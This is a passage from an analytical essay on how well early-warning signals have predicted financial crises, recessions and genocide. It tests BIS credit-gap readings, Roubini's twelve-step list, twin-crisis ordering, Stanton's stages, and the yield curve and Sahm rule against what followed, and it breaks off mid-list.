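There is no direct measure of how badly a country suffered, so they treated severity as a hidden quantity and estimated it from four visible ones: the changes during 2008 in GDP, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. The model has two parts:

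visible measure = *β* × severity + error

severity = *γ* × cause + error

Estimating both together gives a *γ* for each candidate cause, which shows whether countries with more of it fared worse. The severity ranking was mostly sensible. Iceland ranked worst by far, with share prices down 90% and its credit rating collapsing. Japan looked almost untouched because the yen rose, even though its economy had shrunk sharply around the end of the year.

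Rose and Spiegel added possible causes of the crisis one at a time, controlling for population and income, and tested each in five versions of their model. The rise in house prices from 2003 to 2006 had no reliable effect, and neither did most measures of the quality of bank regulation. Countries with current account deficits did worse in four of the five versions, but the link disappeared when the model allowed for differences between regions and income groups. With more than sixty possible causes tested, about three should pass a 5% significance test by luck alone, so scattered successes deserve little weight.

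Only the rise in the stock market before the crisis was consistently linked to the severity of the crisis. Even this result is weaker than it looks, because one of the four measures of severity is the fall in share prices, and the markets that had risen most had the most room to fall.

Rose and Spiegel concluded that model-based early warning systems were unlikely to predict future crises accurately, because economists who could not explain the pattern of a past crisis would hardly be able to predict the date of the next. They saw three possible reasons for their own failure to explain the pattern of the 2008 crisis. The causes might have differed from country to country, a common global shock might have hit countries regardless of their own condition, or the crisis might have spread from one country (plausibly the United States) to the others.

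Their result is weaker evidence about the credit gap than it seems. Their main credit variables are the levels of private credit and of bank credit relative to GDP in 2006. A rich country with a large financial system has a high level every year, whether or not it is having a boom, and the credit gap is measured against a trend to remove that permanent difference. Even so, bank credit was a significant predictor of severity in three of the five versions. They also studied a different outcome from the one the BIS tries to predict. A country can have a deep recession because its exports collapse, even if its banks survive.

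Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. To guard against hindsight, they drew their candidate indicators from 83 earlier studies. Foreign reserves and the real exchange rate had most often been statistically significant, in 50 and 48 studies respectively, compared with 22 for credit growth. Frankel and Saravelos then tested whether 2007 readings of these and other variables predicted the damage in 2008–09, measured by falls in currencies, share prices, GDP and industrial production and by whether a country borrowed from the IMF.

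Reserves consistently predicted how badly the 2008 crisis affected a country. In an exploratory test, countries with reserves below 132% of their external debt tended to have a worse than median fall in GDP. A rise in the real exchange rate over the preceding years predicted a fall in the currency, but not much else. Countries where credit had grown fastest relative to GDP over five years had larger falls in share prices and GDP, though they were no more likely to turn to the IMF.

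Frankel and Saravelos think the difference comes mainly from how the crisis was dated. Rose and Spiegel used the calendar year 2008, which includes more than eight months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September and ends while output was still falling. Frankel and Saravelos measured currencies and share prices from the day Lehman failed to 9 March 2009, when world share prices reached their lowest point, and GDP from the second quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2009. If a currency or stock market rose for months and then crashed, measuring from the start of the year can hide most of the crash.

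This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Rose and Spiegel later extended their data to cover 2009 and still found few clear and reliable indicators, apart from some sign that countries with current account surpluses coped better. Frankel and Saravelos replied that the extension still used annual data. But Frankel and Saravelos had chosen their own window after the event, when the start and end of the worst phase were known. They had also run more than 300 simple regressions in the exploratory stage, of which about 30 would look significant at the 10% level even if none of the indicators were related to the outcomes.

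The studies also address different questions, which may matter more than the dates. Frankel and Saravelos say they studied countries hit by a shock from abroad, not the countries where it began. Reserves help a country withstand a sudden flight of foreign money. A credit gap is supposed to show that a country is building up to a crisis of its own, and it could do that well but still be a poor guide to how an outside shock will affect the country. Neither study tested the gap, so neither confirms nor refutes the BIS result.

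### The table of March 2018

Aldasoro and colleagues ended their article by applying the indicators to data from June 2017, which gives the method something close to a real-time record. Their table had 26 rows, one of them an average for three central European countries. A red cell meant that an indicator had passed its stand-alone threshold in the table above, which was set to catch two thirds of past crises. An amber cell meant that it had passed a lower threshold, set to catch 90%. Nine economies had at least one red cell.

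Enough time has passed since 2008 to test credit-boom indicators against later crises. In *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, Laeven and Valencia (2026) list every systemic banking crisis they can identify from 1970 to the end of 2025, 164 including borderline cases. They searched IMF reports for about 250 terms that suggest banking trouble, then judged each candidate by hand.

| Economy | Red indicators in March 2018 | Latest systemic banking crisis, 1970–2025 |
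|---|---|---|
| Canada | Credit gap, total debt service | None listed |
| China | Credit gap, total debt service | 1998 |
| Hong Kong | Credit gap, total debt service | None listed |
| Switzerland | Credit gap | 2008 (borderline) |
| Russia | Total and household debt service | 2008 (borderline) |
| Turkey | Total debt service | 2000 |
| Korea | Household debt service | 1997 |
| Thailand | Household debt service | 1997 |
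| Norway | Cross-border claims | 1991 |

No crisis followed in any of the nine rows with red cells or in the other 17, so the table produced nine false alarms, 17 true negatives, and no hits or misses. Some readings were barely above the threshold, such as Norway's 34.4 against a threshold of 34. Others were far above it, especially Hong Kong's credit gap of 30.7, which was more than three times the threshold. The combined indicator with property prices was no better, since it was on for Canada, Hong Kong and Thailand, and also for Indonesia and Malaysia, which had no red cells.

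The crises that began in these years were elsewhere. Laeven and Valencia added 13 episodes to those in their previous edition, including Lebanon in 2019, and most followed shocks from outside the financial sector. Several were in oil-producing countries after the oil price collapsed in late 2014. The BIS table did not cover those countries, and a credit-boom indicator is not designed to predict crises that follow such shocks.

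### Whether 2023 counts

The United States had no red cell in 2018, and its credit gap was −6.9. In 2023 three American regional banks failed within two months, starting with Silicon Valley Bank, and Credit Suisse, the second-largest bank in Switzerland, had to be sold to UBS. Counting these events as systemic crises would change the indicators' record.

Laeven and Valencia decided that they were not. Their definition requires significant distress in the banking system together with a significant government response, which normally means at least three of six measures:

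- a deposit freeze or compulsory bank closures
- large nationalisations
- restructuring costs of at least 3% of GDP
- emergency lending of at least 5% of deposits and foreign liabilities
- broad guarantees of bank debts
- asset purchases of at least 5% of GDP

Severe enough bank losses or closures also count as a crisis, even without these measures. In the American case, emergency lending peaked at about 1% of bank liabilities, the guarantees covered particular banks instead of the whole system, and restructuring cost taxpayers nothing. The three banks held 2% of the country's deposits.

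The decision on Switzerland in 2023 was closer. Credit Suisse held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets, short of the 20% in closures that would have been enough by itself. The central bank's emergency lending came to about a fifth of Swiss GDP but only 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just under the 5% threshold. The 2008 entry for Switzerland, included as a borderline case, shows emergency lending of 4.6%. The government also spent 1.1% of GDP on restructuring in the 2008 episode and nothing in the 2023 one, which is a reason to treat them differently, but a reader could reasonably call 2023 borderline too. Angeloni, Claessens and colleagues (2024), in *Much Money, Little Capital, and Few Reforms*, stress that large public interventions were necessary once again.

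Counting 2023 as a crisis in both countries would do little to improve the 2018 table's record. The Swiss failure came nearly six years after the reading, outside the three-year horizon, and the United States would become a missed crisis. The cause was also of a kind the indicators do not measure. Angeloni and colleagues blame years of low interest rates, which left banks with large short-term deposits and long-term assets, and the withdrawals after rates rose. Aldasoro and colleagues had warned that their table covered only vulnerabilities linked to credit and property booms.

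### The 50% rule and the BIS's defences

The BIS's rule of thumb is that a breach means roughly a 50% chance of a crisis, so four or five of the nine economies in the red zone should have had one. If their risks were independent, the chance of no crises would be 1 in 512. The chance is higher than that because banking crises come in international waves, but the absence of any crisis is still hard to reconcile with a 50% risk.

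The indicators were red about as often as they usually are in quiet periods, but no crises followed. Four of the 26 rows had a red credit gap (15%) and five had a red total debt service ratio (19%), compared with historical false-alarm rates of about 21% and 15% implied by the 2018 article. For an indicator this accurate, the 50% rule fits a base rate of about 20%, which a sample that includes the 2008 wave of crises may have. At a base rate of 5%, a breach means only about a 17% chance of a crisis, and nine breaches with no crisis would happen nearly one time in five.

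An earlier BIS list did no better. *Early warning indicators* (BIS, 2016) identified Canada, China, Turkey and a group of six Asian economies as having credit gaps above 10, and stated that serious banking strains had followed two thirds of such readings within three years. No crisis has followed in any of these economies. The article also warned that the figures took no account of stronger regulation. The two-thirds figure may come from the confusion that Aldasoro and colleagues warned about two years later, since the BIS also sets its thresholds to catch two thirds of crises. The two lists share several countries and cover nearly the same years, so together they are hardly more than one test.

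The BIS economists stated their defences before the outcome was known, which makes those defences more credible than excuses offered afterwards. One is that the credit gap tends to signal a crisis five to seven years early. Seven years from June 2017 ended in mid-2024, and the crisis database covers another 18 months, so this defence was fair in 2020 but no longer holds for this set of readings.

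The better defence is that the world has changed since the crises used to set the thresholds. Aldasoro and colleagues mentioned tighter rules for banks and the larger foreign reserves of emerging economies. Laeven and Valencia likewise credit stronger bank capital and regulation, together with prompt support from governments and central banks, with preventing a wave of banking crises during the pandemic. The pandemic began within the table's three-year horizon and was about as severe a test as any indicator could face. Some of the nine may well have been fragile and avoided a crisis because of public support, but the table alone cannot show which.

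If this defence is right, the old thresholds and the 50% rule apply to a banking system that no longer exists, and officials do not know how much risk a red cell indicates today. Resetting the thresholds would require data from new crises, and by Laeven and Valencia's count no economy in the 2018 table has had one since 2008.

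## Roubini's twelve steps and other lists that claim an order

Credit gaps and reserve ratios measure how vulnerable a country is, but not how far a crisis has gone. A list of stages is meant to show that, so that anyone who sees stage five arrive can expect stage six next. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, published the best-known recent example on 5 February 2008, seven months before Lehman Brothers failed.

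### The list of February 2008

Roubini (2008), in *The Rising Risk of a Systemic Financial Meltdown*, assumed the United States was already in a severe recession and set out twelve "steps or stages" by which the recession could bring down the financial system. The table follows the text reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Nouriel Roubini’s Doomsday Scenario* (2008). It shows which steps Roubini described as already under way and when each one became critical.

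| Step | Already under way? | What happened | In its listed place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Worst US housing recession, with prices down 20–30% | Yes | Prices fell about 27% from their 2006 peak, reaching their low in 2012 | Started first, finished last |
| 2. Mortgage losses spread beyond the riskiest borrowers | Yes | The government took over the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 | Started in place |
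| 3. Defaults on credit cards, car loans and student loans | Yes | Credit card losses peaked in 2009–10 | No, after step 12 |
| 4. Downgrades of the companies that insure bonds | No | Two rating agencies downgraded the largest insurers in June 2008 | Yes |
| 5. Meltdown in commercial property loans | No | Most losses came in 2009–10 | No, after step 12 |
| 6. Failure of a large regional or national bank | No | IndyMac failed in July 2008 and Washington Mutual in September | Yes |
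| 7. Losses on loans for company buyouts | Yes | Loan prices hit bottom in December 2008 | No, after step 11 |
| 8. Wave of corporate defaults, above 10% | No | The default rate on risky company debt passed 10% in 2009 | No, after step 12 |
| 9. Collapse of "shadow banks", such as investment banks and money market funds | Partly | Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Lehman and a money market fund in September | Partly, since Bear Stearns came before steps 4 and 6 |
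| 10. Stock markets fall as investors expect a severe recession | Partly | US shares fell 57% between October 2007 and March 2009, fastest in autumn 2008 | Yes |
| 11. Lending between banks and other markets dry up | Partly | August 2007, then far worse in September and October 2008 | Same weeks as step 10 |
| 12. Spiral of losses, forced sales and shrinking credit | No | September 2008 to early 2009 | Same weeks as steps 10 and 11 |

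Roubini was most clearly right about the outcome. He expected the recession to last four to six quarters. It lasted six, or 18 months, and reduced GDP by about 4%. According to his figures in Mullins (2008), *Nouriel Roubini to Congress*, a typical postwar recession lasts 10 months and reduces GDP by 2%. Roubini (2008), in *The Current U.S. Recession and the Risks of a Systemic Financial Crisis*, told a committee of Congress on 26 February that the recession had begun in December 2007. At the time of his testimony, panels of forecasters still gave only even odds of a recession.

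Roubini's estimate of the financial losses was also closer than others. In March 2008, *Going, going, gone* (Wolf, 2008) compared his figure of $1–2 trillion with $500 billion from Goldman Sachs and the $100 billion that Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had given in July 2007. By April 2009 the IMF expected $2.7 trillion of losses on American assets.

However, the forecast came late. *The First Global Financial Crisis of the 21st Century* (Felton and Reinhart, 2008) dates the start of the crisis to August 2007, so Roubini predicted how bad an existing crisis would become. He also gave no number, only a "rising and significant probability". Wolf (2008), in *Why Washington’s rescue cannot end the crisis story*, considered the scenario a plausible worst case but not the most likely outcome. If Roubini meant 70% and Wolf 20%, the crash favours Roubini's estimate over Wolf's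 by 3.5 to 1. That is useful evidence, but Roubini could still have been lucky.

All twelve of Roubini's steps happened in some form, but they probably count as only two or three independent hits. Most of them shared a cause, a steep fall in house prices in a country with too much debt, and seven were already at least partly under way. If the steps had been independent, it would have been surprising for all twelve to happen, because even steps that were each 90% likely would all happen only 28% of the time. This is a reason for caution about any long chain of predictions, including the AI 2027 scenario.

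Step nine is the most impressive. In it, Roubini named the kinds of firm that would fail, including "one or two" large broker-dealers, the investment banks that trade securities. He got other details wrong. He expected a few very large home builders to go bankrupt, but the largest survived. He also thought central banks could not rescue shadow banks directly the way they could ordinary banks, but the Federal Reserve began lending to investment banks in March 2008.

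The order of Roubini's twelve steps was mostly wrong. Naked Capitalism read the first eight as conditions that put the financial system under stress and the last four as the resulting crisis. Even on that looser reading, four of the eight conditions became acute after the panic of September 2008 began.

Roubini's causal links did not hold up well either. He expected the bond insurers' downgrades to trigger the next round of the spiral, but the worst came three months later, when Lehman failed. He also expected corporate defaults to ruin firms that had sold insurance against them. But AIG, the largest casualty among firms that sold default insurance, needed a rescue in September 2008, about a year before corporate defaults peaked, because of the insurance it had sold on mortgage securities.

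In *Nouriel Roubini*, an InvestmentNews interview after Bear Stearns collapsed, Roubini said he was not surprised and pointed back to his twelve steps. But the fall of a big broker-dealer was part of step nine, and steps four, five, six and eight had not yet happened, so a reader counting steps could not have known whether the crisis was nearly over or had barely started.

### Roubini's other warnings

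In February 2005 Roubini and the economist Brad Setser warned of a hard landing in 2005 or 2006. They expected foreign central banks to stop financing the American trade deficit, which would sink the dollar and push up interest rates. No such crisis came, and in the panic of 2008 the dollar rose.

Roubini did better once he turned to housing. By 2006 he was predicting a recession, according to a later account on the blog Daily Kos. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2007, he was the only pessimist on the opening panel and warned of a subprime meltdown, an end to cheap credit and rising oil prices. The Davos warning is better evidence of foresight than the twelve steps because it came before the credit markets seized up.

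Roubini's later record is weaker. In 2018 he and a co-author gave ten reasons to expect a financial crisis and global recession by 2020. A recession came that year, but a pandemic caused it. In autumn 2022 he predicted a long and ugly American recession starting by the end of the year, and none followed. In February 2023 he considered the risks in many ways even more severe than in 2008. The American bank failures that spring fell short of a systemic crisis by Laeven and Valencia's definition.

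Two weeks after the list came out, Riley (2008) called Roubini a "constant prophet of doom" in *12 steps to meltdown*. If Roubini nearly always warned of a crisis, his success in 2008 is weak evidence that another of his warnings would be right. The reasoning behind each warning deserves more weight than that success. He had the wrong mechanism in 2005 and the right one in 2007, and a reader who checked the state of the mortgage market could have told the two apart to some extent.

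### Banking crises before currency crises

Carmen Reinhart and Graciela Kaminsky, two of the economists behind the signals method, made a much simpler claim about the order of two main events. *The Twin Crises* (1999) found that banking problems typically come before a currency crisis, which then makes the banking crisis worse. The paper covered 26 banking crises and 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. A currency crisis followed within two years of the start of 46% of the banking crises, compared with a 29% chance in an ordinary two-year period. Currency crises showed no such link to later banking crises, which followed 8% of them, compared with an ordinary rate of 10%.

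They also counted 19 "twin" crises, but that figure cannot support the claim about order, because they defined a twin as a banking crisis followed by a currency crisis within four years. Pairs in which the currency crisis came first would not have counted.

Glick and Hutchison (1999), in *Banking and Currency Crises*, ran a wider test on 90 countries from 1975 to 1997, including countries that had avoided both kinds of crisis. The table shows how many banking crises had a currency crisis around the same time.

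| | Currency crisis the year before | Same year | Year after | Ordinary rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 countries (90 banking crises) | 11% | 16% | 15% | 11% |
| 32 emerging markets (46 banking crises) | 9% | 24% | 20% | 11% |

Across all countries, banking crises and currency crises come first about equally often, and 59% of banking crises had no currency crisis within a year before or after. In emerging markets banking crises do tend to come first, but only by about nine cases to four. If both orders were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur about 13% of the time.

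Glick and Hutchison's regressions use more of the data and strengthen the case that banking crises tend to come first. In emerging markets, a banking crisis in either of the previous two years raised the chance of a currency crisis by about 11 percentage points, or 9 after allowing for an overvalued currency, low reserves and weak exports. Past currency crises did not help to predict banking crises in any group of countries. The order is probably real in emerging markets, but it is a tendency with many exceptions. Reinhart and Kaminsky themselves accepted that when both crises have the same causes, which one appears first may be "a matter of circumstance".

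### Stages of a mania

Minsky and Kindleberger's account of lending booms also has an order. In Kindleberger's version, published in 1978, a shock such as a new technology or the end of a war creates new ways to make money. Credit expands and a boom begins. In the euphoria that follows, people buy simply because prices are rising. Then insiders start to sell, prices stall and borrowers come under strain, a stage Kindleberger called financial distress. Finally, investors panic and rush to sell.

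Minsky described a parallel change in how people borrow. At first most borrowers can pay both interest and principal out of income. Later many can pay only the interest, and at the end some can pay neither unless the price of what they bought keeps rising.

Some evidence supports the broad order. Reinhart and Kaminsky found that crises strike as an economy enters a recession after a long boom, which fits the weakening of property prices before crises in the BIS data. But both findings describe booms that ended in a crisis. Kindleberger likewise built his stages from famous crashes, and he set no threshold or time limit for any stage. Several of the economies that the BIS flagged in 2018 had credit booms that would have fitted his early stages, but no crisis followed.

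### Stanton's stages of genocide

Gregory Stanton, a former law professor who founded the campaign group Genocide Watch, presented eight stages of genocide to the US State Department in 1996. He later added discrimination and persecution. The Perpetrator Studies Network's *The Ten Stages of Genocide* (2023) dates the current ten-stage version to 2012. The stages are classification (dividing people into "us" and "them"), symbolization, discrimination, dehumanization, organization, polarization, preparation, persecution, extermination and denial.

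Readers often treat Stanton's list as a timeline. The Georgia Commission on the Holocaust's *Genocide Defined* describes it as a blueprint for how groups or countries commit genocide. According to History & Policy's *Genocide twentieth century warnings for the twenty first century*, Stanton thinks genocide moves through the stages.

Stanton (1996), in *The Ten Stages of Genocide*, a page with an afterword from 2022, writes that the stages happen simultaneously and that each can rise and fall. An older version, *The Eight Stages of Genocide* (Stanton, 1998), was closer to a timeline. Stanton denied there too that the process was linear, but added that the later stages must logically follow the earlier ones. A genocide with no prior organization would contradict the 1998 wording, while the current wording allows almost any order. Even denial, the last stage, can come early, because Stanton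 counts impunity for a past genocide both as evidence of denial and as a risk factor for a new genocide.

The remaining claim is that the more of these processes a society has, the nearer it is to genocide. This treats the list as a checklist, much as the signals method adds up its alarms. Statistical forecasts of mass killing offer a better way to test the claim.

Historical research gives more support to Stanton's denial that the stages follow a timeline than to their use in forecasting. Mayersen's *On the Path to Genocide* traces how the danger developed over decades in Rwanda and the Ottoman Empire. In 1962 a United Nations commissioner warned that the tension in Rwanda might lead to the gradual extermination of most of the Tutsi minority. Massacres followed in 1963–64, but the danger then receded, and by the mid-1970s experts expected ethnic unity. The genocide came in 1994. In the Ottoman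 Empire, massacres killed more than 100,000 Armenians in 1894–96. Armenians gained civil equality for the first time in 1908, seven years before the genocide of 1915. In both countries the danger rose, fell and rose again, so nobody could have judged the time remaining from the worst stage reached so far.

The stages may also appear in many places where no genocide follows. The political scientist Scott Straus found that many existing explanations heavily overpredict genocide and neglect cases where it could plausibly have happened but did not, according to Staniland's review of his book *Making and Unmaking Nations*. Stanton credits policymakers who used the model with preventing or stopping genocide in nine places, including Macedonia and Kenya. Some may be real successes, but the list gives no way to tell them from places where the danger would have passed anyway.

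### Why order is hard to test

Stages usually overlap, so their order depends on whether a researcher dates each one by its start or its peak. Roubini's steps on consumer debt and buyout loans had begun before he published the list but were at their worst after Lehman failed, so they fit his order only if dated by their start. In Reinhart and Kaminsky's account, a banking crisis typically starts before the currency crisis and gets worse after it.

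Researchers also have to date the stages afterwards, often knowing the outcome. A bank's loans can go bad for years before anyone notices, and the visible event is usually a government rescue, so a crisis dated by the bad loans starts earlier than one dated by the rescue. Glick and Hutchison's data include a Korean banking crisis in 1994, three years before the currency collapsed, whereas Laeven and Valencia date Korea's crisis to 1997, the year of the collapse. Glick and Hutchison considered it arbitrary to date banking crises by month and used years instead. This leaves the order unknown when a banking crisis and a currency crisis fall in the same year, which was the most common pattern in emerging markets.

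The largest distortion comes from leaving out cases that stop halfway. If 100 countries reach stage four of a list and ten go on to stage five, a researcher who studies only those ten will find that stage four always came first, even though a country at stage four had only a 10% chance of going further. Many staged models rest on samples of this kind. According to Mayersen, Florence Mazian derived a six-stage model of genocide from the Holocaust and the Armenian genocide alone, and comparatively few scholars have included cases where the violence stopped short of genocide.

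A fair test would take every case that reached an early stage, date that stage from information available at the time, and record how many cases reached the next stage and how long they took. A test of Roubini's list would include the American bank failures of 2023, which closely match step six but were not followed by the later steps.

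## Recession signals that failed in 2022 to 2024

Roubini's steps had no thresholds, so readers could disagree about whether one had occurred. The best-known signals of American recessions are much less open to interpretation. Anyone can use public statistics to check whether the yield curve has inverted or the Sahm rule has been triggered, and the Conference Board, a business research group, publishes its Leading Economic Index every month. All three had excellent reputations and signaled a recession between 2022 and 2024, but no recession came.

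### Why economists trusted the signals

A government normally pays a higher interest rate to borrow for ten years than for three months. The *yield curve* plots interest rates against loan length, and it is inverted when the short-term rate is higher. Inversion often happens when a central bank raises short-term rates to slow the economy. Investors who foresee a slowdown also expect the central bank to cut short-term rates later, which lowers the long-term rate today.

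According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the economist Kessel may have been the first, in 1965, to point out that the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates tends to be low when recessions begin. Campbell Harvey developed the link in a 1986 dissertation at the University of Chicago. Estrella and Mishkin's *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, published in June 1996, includes a table that uses this gap to estimate the chance of a recession four quarters ahead. The chance is 10% when the ten-year rate is 0.76 percentage points above the three-month rate, 50% when it is 0.82 points below, and 90% when it is 2.40 points below.

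Estrella and Mishkin also ran an out-of-sample test, re-estimating the model each quarter using only earlier data. The yield curve predicted recessions better than share prices and two indexes of leading indicators did two or more quarters ahead. It did less well before the 1990 recession, when the estimated chance of a recession reached only 25%.

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed her rule to detect recessions that had already begun rather than predict them. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), she proposed that the government send money to households automatically at the start of a recession. The trigger was a rise of at least 0.50 percentage points in the three-month average unemployment rate above its low of the previous 12 months. On the figures available at the time, the rule would have detected the last six recessions before 2019 within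 three months, on average. Its only false alarm since the Second World War had come in 1959, six months before a recession. Sahm considered using the yield curve as the trigger but thought financial indicators produced more false alarms.

The Leading Economic Index combines ten series, including share prices, working hours in manufacturing and the yield curve. The US Commerce Department began publishing a version in 1968, and the Conference Board took it over in 1995. Estrella and Mishkin warned that the index's success could be overstated, because its publishers had often revised it afterwards to improve its performance. They also found that it gave several false signals during the boom of 1982–90. The Conference Board replaced several components again in 2012, so a chart of the current index for the years before the 2008 crisis does not show the values readers saw at the time.

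| Signal | Published | Recessions already known | Later recessions, up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield curve, Harvey | 1986 | 4 since 1968 | 4 |
| Yield curve, Estrella and Mishkin | 1996 | 6 since 1960 | 3 |
| Sahm rule | 2019 | 6 since 1973 | 1 |
| Leading Economic Index, revised version | 2012 | All before 2012 | 1 |

The last column overstates every signal's record because it counts the 2020 recession, which was a poor test. The yield curve inverted in 2019, but bond investors could not have known that a pandemic was coming. The Sahm rule was triggered by the unemployment figures for April 2020, which came out in May, after the official end of the recession. Excluding 2020, Harvey's signal had predicted three recessions since publication, Estrella and Mishkin's had predicted two, and the Sahm rule had detected none.

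### The alarms and what followed

The first warning came from the Leading Economic Index, which fell every month from March 2022. According to Reuters (2024), it signalled a recession from that summer until February 2024. MarketWatch (2024) noted that the index had fallen for longer only in 1973–75 and 2007–09, both times during a recession.

The yield curve inverted in the autumn of 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years. By May 2023 the three-month rate was about 1.7 points above the ten-year rate. Estrella and Mishkin's 1996 table puts the chance of a recession a year later at about 76% for a gap of that size. An updated version, the New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread*, uses data from 1959 to 2009 and this formula:

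chance of recession in 12 months = Φ(−0.533 − 0.633 × spread)

The spread is the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. For May 2023, the result is a 71% probability of recession.

In October 2022 a Bloomberg Economics model with 13 indicators put the chance of a recession within a year at 100%, BNN Bloomberg reported, while 42 economists surveyed by Bloomberg put it at 60%. Forecasters at Claremont McKenna College thought the danger had grown that autumn but did not forecast a recession. Earlier in the year, they had been impressed by how fast employers were hiring.

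The Sahm rule signaled a recession on 2 August 2024. Unemployment had averaged 4.13% from May to July, 0.53 percentage points above its lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. The monthly rate had risen from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.3% in July 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, 2024).

The economy grew by 2.9% in 2023 and 2.8% in 2024. When The Conference Board withdrew its recession signal in February 2024, it still expected growth near zero in the middle of the year, but growth was around 3%. Unemployment stayed between 4.0% and 4.2% in the year after the Sahm alarm, whereas in earlier recessions it had risen by at least two percentage points from its low.

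A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides the official dates of American recessions. As of August 2026, the latest recession on its list began in February 2020. The committee can take a year or so to announce a recession, but one in 2023 or 2024 would be on the list by now. A more recent one is also unlikely. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) gives growth of 4.2% for the third quarter of 2026, and Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reports a warning from Oxford Economics in which the next recession is still to come. However, The Conference Board (2026) put its index at 99.5 for August, below the 102.7 at which it withdrew the recession signal in 2024, though revisions make the two levels only roughly comparable.

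### Explanations offered before and after

Sahm has the strongest claim to having explained a failure in advance. Around New Year 2023, she argued in *The Sahm rule* that if the rule ever failed, it would be that year, because households had saved unusual amounts during the pandemic and could keep spending even if some people lost their jobs. In the failure she described, unemployment would rise half a point and then stop at around 4%. This was close to what happened, except that she expected the alarm in the middle of 2023, a year too early. She also wrote that a recession was still possible, so she was warning about the rule, not forecasting continued growth.

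Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had cited the Sahm rule as evidence that unemployment would probably reach about 6% if a recession came. Sahm replied, partly to him, that the rule was "an empirical regularity" and not a law of nature. Extra savings cannot fully explain the rule's failure, because by most estimates households had spent most of that money by the spring of 2024, and growth continued.

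Sahm added immigration to her reasons shortly before the alarm. Fortune (2024) reported on 29 July that she thought immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were magnifying the rise in unemployment. If many immigrants start looking for work at once, some count as unemployed until they find it, so the unemployment rate can rise without layoffs. That kind of rise does not start the usual spiral, in which laid-off workers spend less and other people lose their jobs as a result.

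On the day her rule signalled a recession, Sahm told Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, that she was not concerned that the country was in one at that moment. Three days later, with share prices falling, Anstey (2024), in *The U.S. is ‘uncomfortably close’ to a recession, says Sahm Rule creator*, reported that she thought the risk was real but that an immediate response from the Federal Reserve would be inappropriate. In a Bloomberg column that week, quoted in TheMoneyIllusion's *Claudia Sahm on the risk of recession*, she wrote that the rule was wrong to indicate a current recession but that the elevated risk strengthened the case for lower interest rates.

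The alarm probably did not help prevent a recession by prompting the Federal Reserve to cut rates by half a point in September. Unemployment had stopped rising by August, and rate cuts usually take many months to affect hiring.

Harvey also foresaw a failure, but later changed his mind. The Star (2023) reported in January 2023 that he expected his own indicator to be wrong for the first time. A year later, *The inventor of the market's most famous recession indicator* (Rosen, 2024) reported that he now expected a recession in the first half of 2024. Harvey said his earlier optimism had depended on the Federal Reserve not raising rates further. The Fed did raise them and his first forecast was still right, so his reasoning deserves less credit than the result suggests.

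The explanation that long-term rates were distorted dates from well before 2022. The Federal Reserve had bought trillions of dollars of bonds, which probably lowered long-term rates and made the curve more likely to invert. In 2018 two of its economists, Engstrom and Sharpe, proposed a measure that avoids long-term bonds by comparing the current three-month rate with the three-month rate investors expect in 18 months. But that measure also turned negative in late 2022, so distorted long-term rates cannot be the main reason for the false alarm. A better explanation may be that investors expected lower short-term rates because they thought inflation would fall, and inflation did fall without a recession. Estrella and Mishkin pointed out in 1996 that the yield curve reflects expectations of both inflation and real interest rates.

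Government spending became a popular explanation for the economy's strength during 2023, when growth was already beating forecasts. The federal deficit roughly doubled that fiscal year, excluding an accounting entry for student loans. Congress had passed the main spending laws by August 2022, so forecasters could have considered the spending in their forecasts, but their high recession probabilities suggest that few gave it much weight.

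Another explanation is that many American borrowers had fixed their interest rates before 2022, so higher rates took less of their income than usual. In June 2024 the economist Menzie Chinn added the debt service ratio (debt payments as a share of income) to a yield-curve model, which then gave a peak chance of recession of only 24% (Econbrowser, 2024). A version that also included foreign yield curves peaked at 41%. The debt service ratio was already well known, and the BIS uses it as an indicator for banking crises, but Chinn published these estimates when most of the predicted recession period had passed. They show that a better model was possible, although a forecaster in 2022 would still have had to choose it over the simpler one.

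### What one failure does to a short record

In January 2023 Harvey could say that his indicator had been right eight times out of eight since 1968. But the blog Noahpinion notes that the yield curve also inverted in 1966 without a recession, so a count that starts with Kessel's observation in 1965 includes a false alarm.

Eight successes would be limited evidence even if there had been no earlier failure. If the true chance of a recession after an inversion were only 69%, eight successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. A simple way to estimate a chance from a short record is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

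estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (alarms + 2)

| Record | Right before 2022 | Estimated chance | Right with the latest alarm | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield curve since 1968 | 8 of 8 | 90% | 8 of 9 | 82% |
| Yield curve since 1965 | 8 of 9 | 82% | 8 of 10 | 75% |
| Yield curve since Harvey's dissertation | 4 of 4 | 83% | 4 of 5 | 71% |
| The same without 2020 | 3 of 3 | 80% | 3 of 4 | 67% |
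| Sahm rule since publication | 1 of 1 | 67% | 1 of 2 | 50% |

One failure lowers the yield curve's estimate by 7 to 13 points, but even 67% is well above the base rate. *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) counts one recession every 64 months since the Second World War, so the chance of one starting in an ordinary two-year period is roughly a third. The yield curve is probably still informative, though much less than its slogan suggests. The Sahm rule's estimate provides very little information because it rests on two cases, one of them the pandemic.

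The published probabilities allow a finer test, because a 76% forecast of recession should earn more credit than a 25% forecast if a recession follows and a larger penalty if none does. By the NBER's dates, the economy has been in recession about 14% of the time since 1945, so a constant forecast of 14% can serve as a benchmark.

- Estrella and Mishkin's model gave a chance of 86.5% for early 1982, when there was a recession. That outcome was about six times as probable under the model as under the benchmark.
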